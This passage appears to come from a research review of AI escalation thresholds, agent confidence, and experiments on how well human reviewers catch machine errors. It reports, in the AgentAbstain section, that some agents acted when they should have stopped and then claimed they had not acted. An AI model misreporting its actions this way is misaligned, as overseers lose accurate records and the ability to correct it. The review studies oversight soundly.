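At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the share rose to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one point, which suggests that the increase was not due to caution. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of their accuracy could justify. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

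Moon then showed the models a proposed answer, the threshold and the missing probability that the answer was correct. The models had to choose whether to give the answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04.

Larger models respond more to the threshold, though imperfectly. Moon cites a study in which four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse than if they had declined every question. In another study, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. An operator who sees more escalations after changing a prompt should therefore test the new prompt at several thresholds, because the wording alone may have caused the rise.

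### Moving the threshold outside the model

An alternative is to get a confidence score from the model, recalibrate it and let ordinary software apply the threshold, so that raising the threshold can't increase the number of answers. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier answer was correct, and read the probability it gave to each reply. This clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50% when the scores were recalibrated on the test questions themselves. But it did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75% when the scores were recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another. The method applies the threshold consistently, but it still needs labelled cases like those the agent will meet.

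In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a regression on labelled cases to estimate whether a language model's content moderation label was right. The regression used the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels, the confidence it stated, and whether it called the evidence or the policy definition inconclusive. Cases whose estimate fell below a threshold went to a person. Most of the team works at the company Zefr.

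With GPT-4o-mini labelling text, the combined system escalated 148 cases. The best single signal, which was the gap in probability between the two most likely labels, led to 331 escalations. The reported cost was $38 for the combined system, $132 for the single signal and $127 for accepting every label. These figures overstate the benefit because the cost formula double-counts the saving when a reviewer catches an error. It leaves the error out and then subtracts its cost as well.

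The saving can be recalculated from the published accuracy scores, which imply that the combined system caught 105 of the model's 150 errors and the single signal caught 117. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. In units of one error, the totals are:

| Policy | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
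| Best single signal | 331 | 212 | 33 | 245 |
| Combined signals | 148 | 95 | 45 | 140 |

The combined system therefore saves about 7% compared with no review, assuming reviewers are always right. It is still far better than the single signal, which produces a net loss.

The ratio of 0.64 includes reviewers' pay and the revenue lost when errors drive customers away, but not harm to the people who see or post the content. At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only if the label is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If errors do serious harm, the operator should escalate far more cases, and an estimate that ranks cases well becomes more useful.

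On short videos in 12 languages, the combined signals clearly lowered the reported cost for four of nine models and made little or no difference for the other five. Asking the models to reason first made them more confident and less well calibrated, so Bachar and colleagues left those results out of their main comparison. This is consistent with the gains that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found from reasoning, because their models were applying a cost ratio to an accuracy figure they already had rather than judging whether their own answer was right.

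### How errors build up over a task

Agents often take many actions before anyone sees a result. If each action has a 1% chance of ruining the task, and the errors are independent, a 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time. With a 5% chance, it succeeds 8% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

In practice, errors can cluster in certain runs. Lin and colleagues tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 actions. A planning program checked whether each action took the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying together the average accuracies at the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong action by that point. The actual figure was 62%, because wrong actions were concentrated in fewer runs. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

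At each step, the agents also estimated the chance that the whole task would succeed. The next table compares these estimates with the actual outcomes for ALFWorld and a task that required looking up several facts to answer a question. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 points | +29 points |
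| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +30 points | +83 points |

The late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 observations, but the direction is the same for all four. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most of the runs still going near the limit are failing, and the stated confidence does not fall enough to reflect this. In the household tasks, the number of steps taken predicted failure better than the agent's confidence did. Llama's confidence had an AUC of 0.29, so it tended to be higher in runs that failed. On the questions, though, Gemini's confidence separated successes from failures better than the step count did. An operator should compare the two measures before using an agent's confidence to trigger escalation.

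A warning also has to come early. In runs that contained an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. The agents' average confidence in that first mistaken action was about 85%. In roughly six in ten of these runs, the agent later recovered the ground it had lost, but it used up steps doing so. Only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded.

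Training can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the task's outcome. In ALFWorld, this reduced the expected calibration error from 42 points to below 12 without lowering the success rate. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents' estimates were less well calibrated after they saw the completed work than before they started it.

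Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, adds the cost of the remaining steps to the escalation threshold. In the notation used earlier, with k for the cost of a step:

threshold = h − c/L + (steps left × k) / L

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, a review costs 0.05L and each step costs 0.002L, the threshold is 95% with 50 steps left and 85% at the end. It is higher earlier because handing over a task that would fail saves the cost of the remaining steps. The formula leaves out the option of continuing for a few steps to learn more, so the best threshold before the last step can be lower. Shaikh also proves a limit on the extra cost of a poor estimate, and this limit rises with the estimate's calibration error. The only test on real models was small. In it, a coding model handed work to a larger model without using the full stopping rule.

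### Agents that should stop or ask

Sometimes an agent should stop because of the task itself, such as when an instruction is missing or two records disagree. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. Each pair had one task that was safe to carry out and another with a single change that made it wrong to proceed, where the agent had to refuse or ask for clarification.

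The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%. An agent that always acted would score zero. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59% of those where they should have stopped. They were also no more careful with actions that would change something, such as deleting a file or sending an email, than when they only had to write a report, so an operator can't assume that an agent will raise its own threshold for acting when the stakes rise.

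The models did worst on conflicting evidence, getting an average of 28% of pairs right. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned that information to the agent. A cross-check may therefore achieve little if the language model decides how to handle a mismatch. Software can avoid relying on the model's decision by blocking the action until someone resolves the mismatch.

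In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it acted and then reported that it had not acted. Operators therefore need to count escalations using the action log as well as the agent's messages.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask for them, but they had to notice what was missing as they worked. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

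| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

Missing one gap is enough to fail a task in this test. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for asking relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task.

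The "human" in this experiment was another language model, which returned a stored answer whenever a question matched one of the gaps. The experiment therefore did not include the errors human reviewers make when they misunderstand a case or approve a bad answer because they are tired. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes evaluating the agent and its human review together, then choosing the cheapest arrangement that meets a reliability target. To do that, an operator has to measure how accurate its reviewers are when they work with the agent.

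## Experiments on people who review machine decisions

Whether to escalate a case depends partly on h, the chance that the reviewer's decision will be right. Testing reviewers without the AI's answer does not measure h, because seeing that answer can change their decisions. Experimenters therefore compare three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people who see the AI's answer before deciding.

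Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that reported all three. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. All rows of the table except the last compare the combination with the better of the two working alone:

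| Experiments | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| All, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

The AI usually helped people, but on the measures the experimenters chose, the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would on average have outperformed the two together. The result for choosing between fixed options matters most here because approving or holding a payment is such a choice. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

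### When review adds accuracy

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

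Simple arithmetic also plays a part. A reviewer can correct a wrong decision or spoil a right one:

change in accuracy = (error rate × share of errors corrected) − (accuracy × share of right decisions spoiled)

Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI gets 73 right and 27 wrong. A person checking its answers would produce the observed 69% by correcting six errors and changing ten right answers to wrong ones. As an agent improves, the person checking it has fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to change by mistake. If an agent is right 95% of the time, someone who wrongly changes 1% of its right decisions has to correct 19% of its errors to keep accuracy at 95%. Someone who wrongly changes 5% of its right decisions would have to correct 95% of its errors.

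An operator can shift this balance by limiting which decisions reviewers see. If they see only flagged benefit claims, they can't wrongly hold a payment that the agent has approved, though they can still clear a fraudulent claim.

Neither showing how confident the AI was nor explaining its answer, both popular remedies, made a significant difference in the pooled results. The type of participant made no significant difference either.

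### Feedback on outcomes

People may need practice to use such information well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. In the typical experiment, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback on outcomes.

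With feedback, the average g was +0.12, compared with −0.17 without it. The difference was larger where the AI explained its answers:

| Explanations and feedback | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Explanation without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

An explanation may make even a wrong answer more persuasive until people learn which explanations to believe. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

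This is weak evidence that feedback causes the improvement. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero. Berger and colleagues say establishing the cause would take experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

Feedback is also hard to provide at work, because appeals reveal some wrongly refused claims but almost no missed frauds. An operator could mix old claims that investigators have already settled into caseworkers' queues and tell them the answer right after they decide. These claims would also give an estimate of h.

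### Face matches at three security settings

Changing an agent's threshold also changes the errors that reach its reviewers. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues measured this in face recognition (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 2026), where software scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the research.

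The researchers used four commercial algorithms, each of which missed no more than about 1% of true matches. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. The four thresholds mark the edges of three security settings. From each setting, they took the three pairs of different people that the algorithm scored as most alike.

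The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs selected with one algorithm. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person. Reviewers answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false positives from the lowest setting and 21% of those from the highest. For the middle setting, the published sensitivity figures imply about 10%.

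The false positives that remain under a strict threshold are pairs of people who look very much alike, so the reviewer tends to make the same mistake as the software. The paper's discussion overstates the effect as a fall of more than half in the detection rate. In the paper's own figures, the detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%, and the share of errors that reviewers missed more than doubled.

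The next table applies these rates to ten million comparisons between different people. It assumes that reviewers also miss 21% of the false positives above the one-in-a-million threshold, though Edakoth and colleagues expect them to do worse there.

| Rate of false positives the threshold allows | False positives before review | Left after review | Share that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 880 | 9% |
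| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 115 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 21 | 21% |

Raising the threshold still reduces false positives. Moving from the first row to the last cuts the number before review by a factor of 100 and the number after review by a factor of about 42. An operator who measured reviewers at the old threshold and assumed they would do as well at the new one would wrongly expect nine false positives to get through instead of 21.

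The same can happen with benefit claims. In the running example, raising the threshold leaves 98 honest claims wrongly flagged each day. If reviewers clear 80% of them, about 20 stay on hold. But these may be the honest claims that look most like fraud, and if reviewers clear only 60% of the 98, about 39 stay on hold.

Review would also have introduced errors in the face-matching experiment. Participants recognised only 67% of the true matches, so they would have rejected a third of the software's correct answers. They would probably reject fewer in ordinary use, because the researchers chose true matches with relatively low scores, and the nine-to-three mix may have encouraged people to answer "different". The result is still a reason to measure how often reviewers overturn right decisions as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

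How often reviewers caught errors also depended on the algorithm. At the highest setting, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false positives from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth, although all four were similarly accurate on their own. Like a second database or language model, a reviewer is most useful when they would not make the same mistakes as the software. An operator choosing between two equally accurate systems could therefore test which system's errors its staff catch more easily.

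Edakoth and colleagues did not tell participants what the software had decided, because they wanted to measure people's ability without the machine's influence. A reviewer at work, such as a police officer checking a face search, usually knows that the software has proposed a match, so automation bias could raise the share of errors that get through. Trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers, but poorer photographs would make the task harder for everyone.

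### When the machine gets worse

Operators often expect reviewers to notice when a system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set it to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

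Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone, which means they overturned at least 9% of its right answers. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people who judged the same sounds without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

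The experiment also tested a common remedy, which is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer so that it doesn't anchor their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* raises the concern about anchoring in systems where officials only confirm or modify the machine's assessment and never record their own judgement. Schlicker and colleagues had half of their participants classify each sound alone, then see the AI's answer and revise their own if they wished.

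Deciding before seeing the AI's answer showed no sign of the expected benefit. In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, the gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that deciding first does harm. But participants evidently gave up correct first answers when the AI disagreed.

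Participants' ratings suggest why. As the AI deteriorated, their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Operators who tell reviewers how accurate a system is should therefore keep that figure up to date.

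The operator can still use first answers by comparing them with the AI's across all reviewers. Suppose that doctors working alone are right 75% of the time and that their errors are independent of the AI's. Their first answers would agree with the AI's in 70% of cases if the AI is right 90% of the time, in 50% if it is right half the time, and in 25% if it is always wrong. A single doctor might attribute a few disagreements to chance, but the operator would clearly see a fall from 70% to 50% over several hundred cases. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction.

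The artificial setting could have made the malfunction easier or harder to notice than it would be in practice. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a fall to zero, and doctors at work are short of time, but they also have the patient in front of them. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as another warning sign, so it is impossible to tell how much of the final fall came from the AI's answers and how much from the mismatch.

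### Which errors reviewers leave standing

Telling people that a decision came from a machine can make them more willing to accept some errors than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check the mark on a piece of student work. The mark was always five out of ten, but the fair mark was eight in one version and two in the other. Teachers could work this out from a list beside the work that showed which of its five elements were correct. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithm.

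The outcome was the distance between the teacher's own mark and the fair one:

| Error in the original mark | Label: colleague | Label: algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Three points too high | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too low, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an algorithm, rather than a colleague, had made it. The raw difference was 0.2 points. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.3 points, or 22% of the error left under the colleague's label. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Under both labels, teachers corrected only part of the error, even though it was plain from the list in front of them.

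The effect seemed stronger among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the estimates for some of these groups overlap. If this difference is real, familiarity with technology does not by itself make someone a better reviewer.

The reason for the asymmetry is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers' belief that a strict algorithm was competent, but they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They collected these ratings after the teachers had given their marks, and they treat the analysis as suggestive.

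A mark that is too low resembles a wrongly held payment or a wrongly rejected loan application, because the person loses something they should have had. If caseworkers behave like these teachers, review will be weakest on the errors that hurt the people affected. One marking exercise cannot show that caseworkers do, but an operator can check by measuring separately how often reviewers correct errors that hurt people and errors that favour them.

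Reviewers may also fail to focus on the biggest errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants chose whether to take each set of estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

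Participants who could adjust did not simply wave the estimates through. They changed 63% of them, but their predictions ended up slightly less accurate than those of the group that could not: off by 18.0 percentile places on average, compared with 17.4. They also intervened less where it mattered most:

| Estimate | Share adjusted | Average size of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Large error (at least 26 places) | 60% | 9.6 places |
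| Smaller error | 64% | 11.3 places |

Participants adjusted the model's estimates about as often as another person's, but they made smaller adjustments to the model's. This fits a mild form of automation bias.

The participants probably failed on large errors for a simpler reason, which is that they saw the same facts about each pupil as the model used. Anyone who sees only a weak profile will underestimate a pupil whose score is excellent. Their review might have worked better if they had been able to look up the pupils' school marks. They also received no feedback, so they could not learn which of their adjustments helped.

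Even so, people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its estimates. They chose it over the other person 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimates, and seven percentage points more often when they could change them. They were also more confident in the results. Staff's enthusiasm for a review step is therefore not evidence that it makes decisions more accurate.

### Discriminatory recommendations

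Operators may also rely on reviewers to catch unequal treatment of groups. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

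A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models to the same limited extent. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than as automation bias.

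The generic model still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

A weak influence can have this effect because it always pushes in the same direction. If a model makes a reviewer 55% likely to pick the man in each of 1,000 evenly matched pairs, about 550 men and 450 women get the job. Each choice looks like the reviewer's own, and the bias is visible only in the totals across many decisions, so detecting it requires an audit.

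EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported. The professionals probably reduced the effect of the generic model's discrimination by ignoring much of its advice. But they ignored the fair model's advice just as often, so they were reluctant to follow either model rather than detecting discrimination.

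Interviews with 13 of the participants point to another obstacle. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An instruction to "use your judgement" neither resolves that conflict nor provides that guidance.

### Designing the review around measured accuracy

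Given these experiments, it is risky to assume any particular value of h. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose using people's measured accuracy at each AI score to choose which cases to automate. The operator does not need to know whether reviewers trust the AI too much or too little, because the measured accuracy already includes the effect of either.

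Suppose an operator tests its reviewers on settled cases and finds the following, with a review costing 5% as much as an error:

| Chance that the AI is right | Reviewers' accuracy when they see its answer | Gain from review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97% | −1 point | Act |
| 90% | 97% | +7 points | Escalate |
| 75% | 90% | +15 points | Escalate |
| 60% | 62% | +2 points | Act |

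If the four kinds of case are equally common, the reviewers are right 86.5% of the time on average. Using that average as h gives an escalation threshold of 81.5%, so the agent would keep the cases at 90% and escalate those at 60%. Both choices are wrong, because in the measurements reviewers improved accuracy a lot at 90% and almost not at all at 60%, where the cases are about as hard for people as for the machine. If errors in the 60% cases do serious harm, the operator needs better information or a safe default.

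These measurements require many cases. With 100 cases at a given score and a true accuracy of 90%, the estimate can easily be off by six percentage points, which is more than the cost of a review in this example. With 400 cases, the margin falls to about three points. The measurements also apply only to the test conditions. In the face-matching experiment, reviewers' accuracy changed when a new threshold changed the cases they saw, and accuracy may also change with the workload or the screen design.

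The same test can compare ways of presenting the AI's output. An operator could show some reviewers an exact score, others a coarser label such as "high risk" or "low risk", and others nothing. The coarser label contains less information, so it can help only if reviewers misread the exact score or rely on it too much. Measuring accuracy under each version would show which works best for that group of reviewers.

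Software can also combine the two judgements. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements statistically has often beaten either alone, which didn't happen in most experiments where people saw the AI's output and made the final choice. In the claims example, suppose a caseworker judges each flagged claim without seeing the score, and keeps 95% of the fraudulent claims and clears 80% of the honest ones. When the caseworker clears a claim, the odds of fraud fall to a sixteenth (5/80) of their previous value. For a claim in the top band, the probability of fraud falls from 59% to 8%.

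At the earlier threshold of 20%, the department should pay this claim. When missed frauds cost more, the threshold falls to just under 5%, and the software would hold the payment even though the caseworker had cleared it. The combination may be more accurate, but it would not count as human review in the sense used here because the caseworker can no longer change the decision.

Splitting a task avoids this conflict by giving each part to either the person or the software, whichever does it better. Software might check the figures in a claim while a caseworker judges the claimant's explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend research on dividing tasks this way but found only three experiments that had fixed the division in advance. The average g was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to show whether splitting the task helps.

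### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experimenters need errors to study, so they make errors common. The heart-sound AI was wrong in at least 10% of cases, and every mark that the Greek teachers saw was wrong. If an agent errs in 1% of cases, a session of 30 cases, the usual length in the papers that Berger and colleagues examined, would contain no errors about three-quarters of the time. A caseworker who reviews 45 claims a day would see an error about every two days. Short experiments can't show whether that person is still looking for errors after six months.

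These experiments also need tasks with known answers, which usually means limiting reviewers to the information in the file. In practice, a caseworker can phone the claimant, and a doctor can examine the patient. This extra information is one of the main reasons for having a person review a decision, so experiments without it may underestimate what reviewers contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, because these offer no baseline for comparison.

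The consequences also differ from those at work. The Greek teachers earned a 50-cent donation to charity for each survey they completed, and no pupil received the mark. At work, a reviewer may fear blame for overruling a system that turns out to be right or approving one that turns out to be wrong. Managers may also count how many cases a reviewer clears per hour. These pressures could make people more or less careful, and a laboratory task cannot show which.

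The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles approval before action. The results are less informative about a person who watches an agent take hundreds of steps and has to decide when to stop it.

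## Field trials and records of systems in use

Studies of working systems avoid many of the laboratory's artificial conditions. But unless researchers assign cases at random, the cases that get AI support may already differ from those that don't.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial tested whether software could use a risk score to choose which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.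 A radiologist therefore still read every scan, and the only decision the software made alone was whether to add a second reader.

The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists turned these marks on after reading the scan themselves. They had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

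| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Healthy women recalled for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), while recalling almost the same number of healthy women.

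The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the upper limit was an 18% increase, so the AI arrangement passed. The result does not show that the arrangement reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both decreases and increases.

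Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. The two numbers would be about equal if all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed during the follow-up. Chance may explain part of the difference. The remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or never caused symptoms, but detecting them raises sensitivity in either case.

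Finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to progress. That is reassuring, but the trial measured neither unnecessary diagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

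Selection is a small problem in this trial because only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part. The software failed on 342 scans, which then had a standard reading, but the researchers still counted these women in the AI group, so the failures could not make its results look better than they were. A bigger limitation is that the trial can't separate the effects of three differences between the AI and comparison groups: the number of readers, the marks on the scans and the instruction to recall the top 1%. The trial also used one manufacturer's scanners in one region of Sweden, and 11 of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year.

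MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, but another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested this option by comparing several readings of the same women's scans. Each woman served as her own comparison, so differences between groups of women could not distort the result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (interval 7% fewer to 4% more). These figures don't show how many healthy women each arrangement would recall.

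Sánchez describes a trial that removed specialist review altogether. Software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, detecting 87.2% of those who had it and correctly clearing 90.7% of those who did not. The trial compared these results with targets set in advance for the US regulator. It therefore supports using the software where no specialist is available, but cannot show whether adding a specialist would have helped.

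### Scores shown to judges and admissions officers

Unlike the MASAI software, which changed how many people looked at a scan, a risk score in court usually only adds to what the judge knows. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, combines nine factors into a points score for an arrested person. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review in which six pretrial tools, including this one, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

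Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed a randomised trial that compared cases where the judge received this assessment with cases where the judge did not. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), providing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

Because the scores were assigned at random, judges could not consult them only in difficult cases. But a judge who hears cases with and without scores can learn from the scores and apply the lesson in cases without one, which would make the effect look smaller. The average effect can also be small even if the effects on individual decisions are larger, for example if the score made judges stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed a wider set of studies, mostly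 American, and similarly found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They did not search the literature exhaustively, so they may have missed exceptions.

Lee and colleagues tested whether arbitrary differences in a model's score change reviewers' decisions. Two equally good models can score the same person differently, and it seems unfair for that person's future to depend on which one the operator happened to install. The researchers trained two models on past admissions decisions at a selective American university, one on a single year of decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they placed 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

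Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, so the true effect may be zero. Lee and colleagues describe this as little evidence of sensitivity. However, only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of 0.42 points would raise an applicant's chances by about a tenth, and one of 1.1 points by more than a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a strong influence, but the effect could still be large enough to matter to an applicant.

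If officers did rely on the score, its effect should grow as the two scores move further apart, but it did not do so consistently. The published admission rates imply that the higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 percentage points when the scores were three deciles apart, and lowered them by about 4.3 points when they were five deciles apart. The paper's breakdown prints the differences for one of the two models with the sign reversed, but correcting this leaves the pattern just as erratic. Chance is a more likely explanation than officers trusting moderate differences and reacting against large ones.

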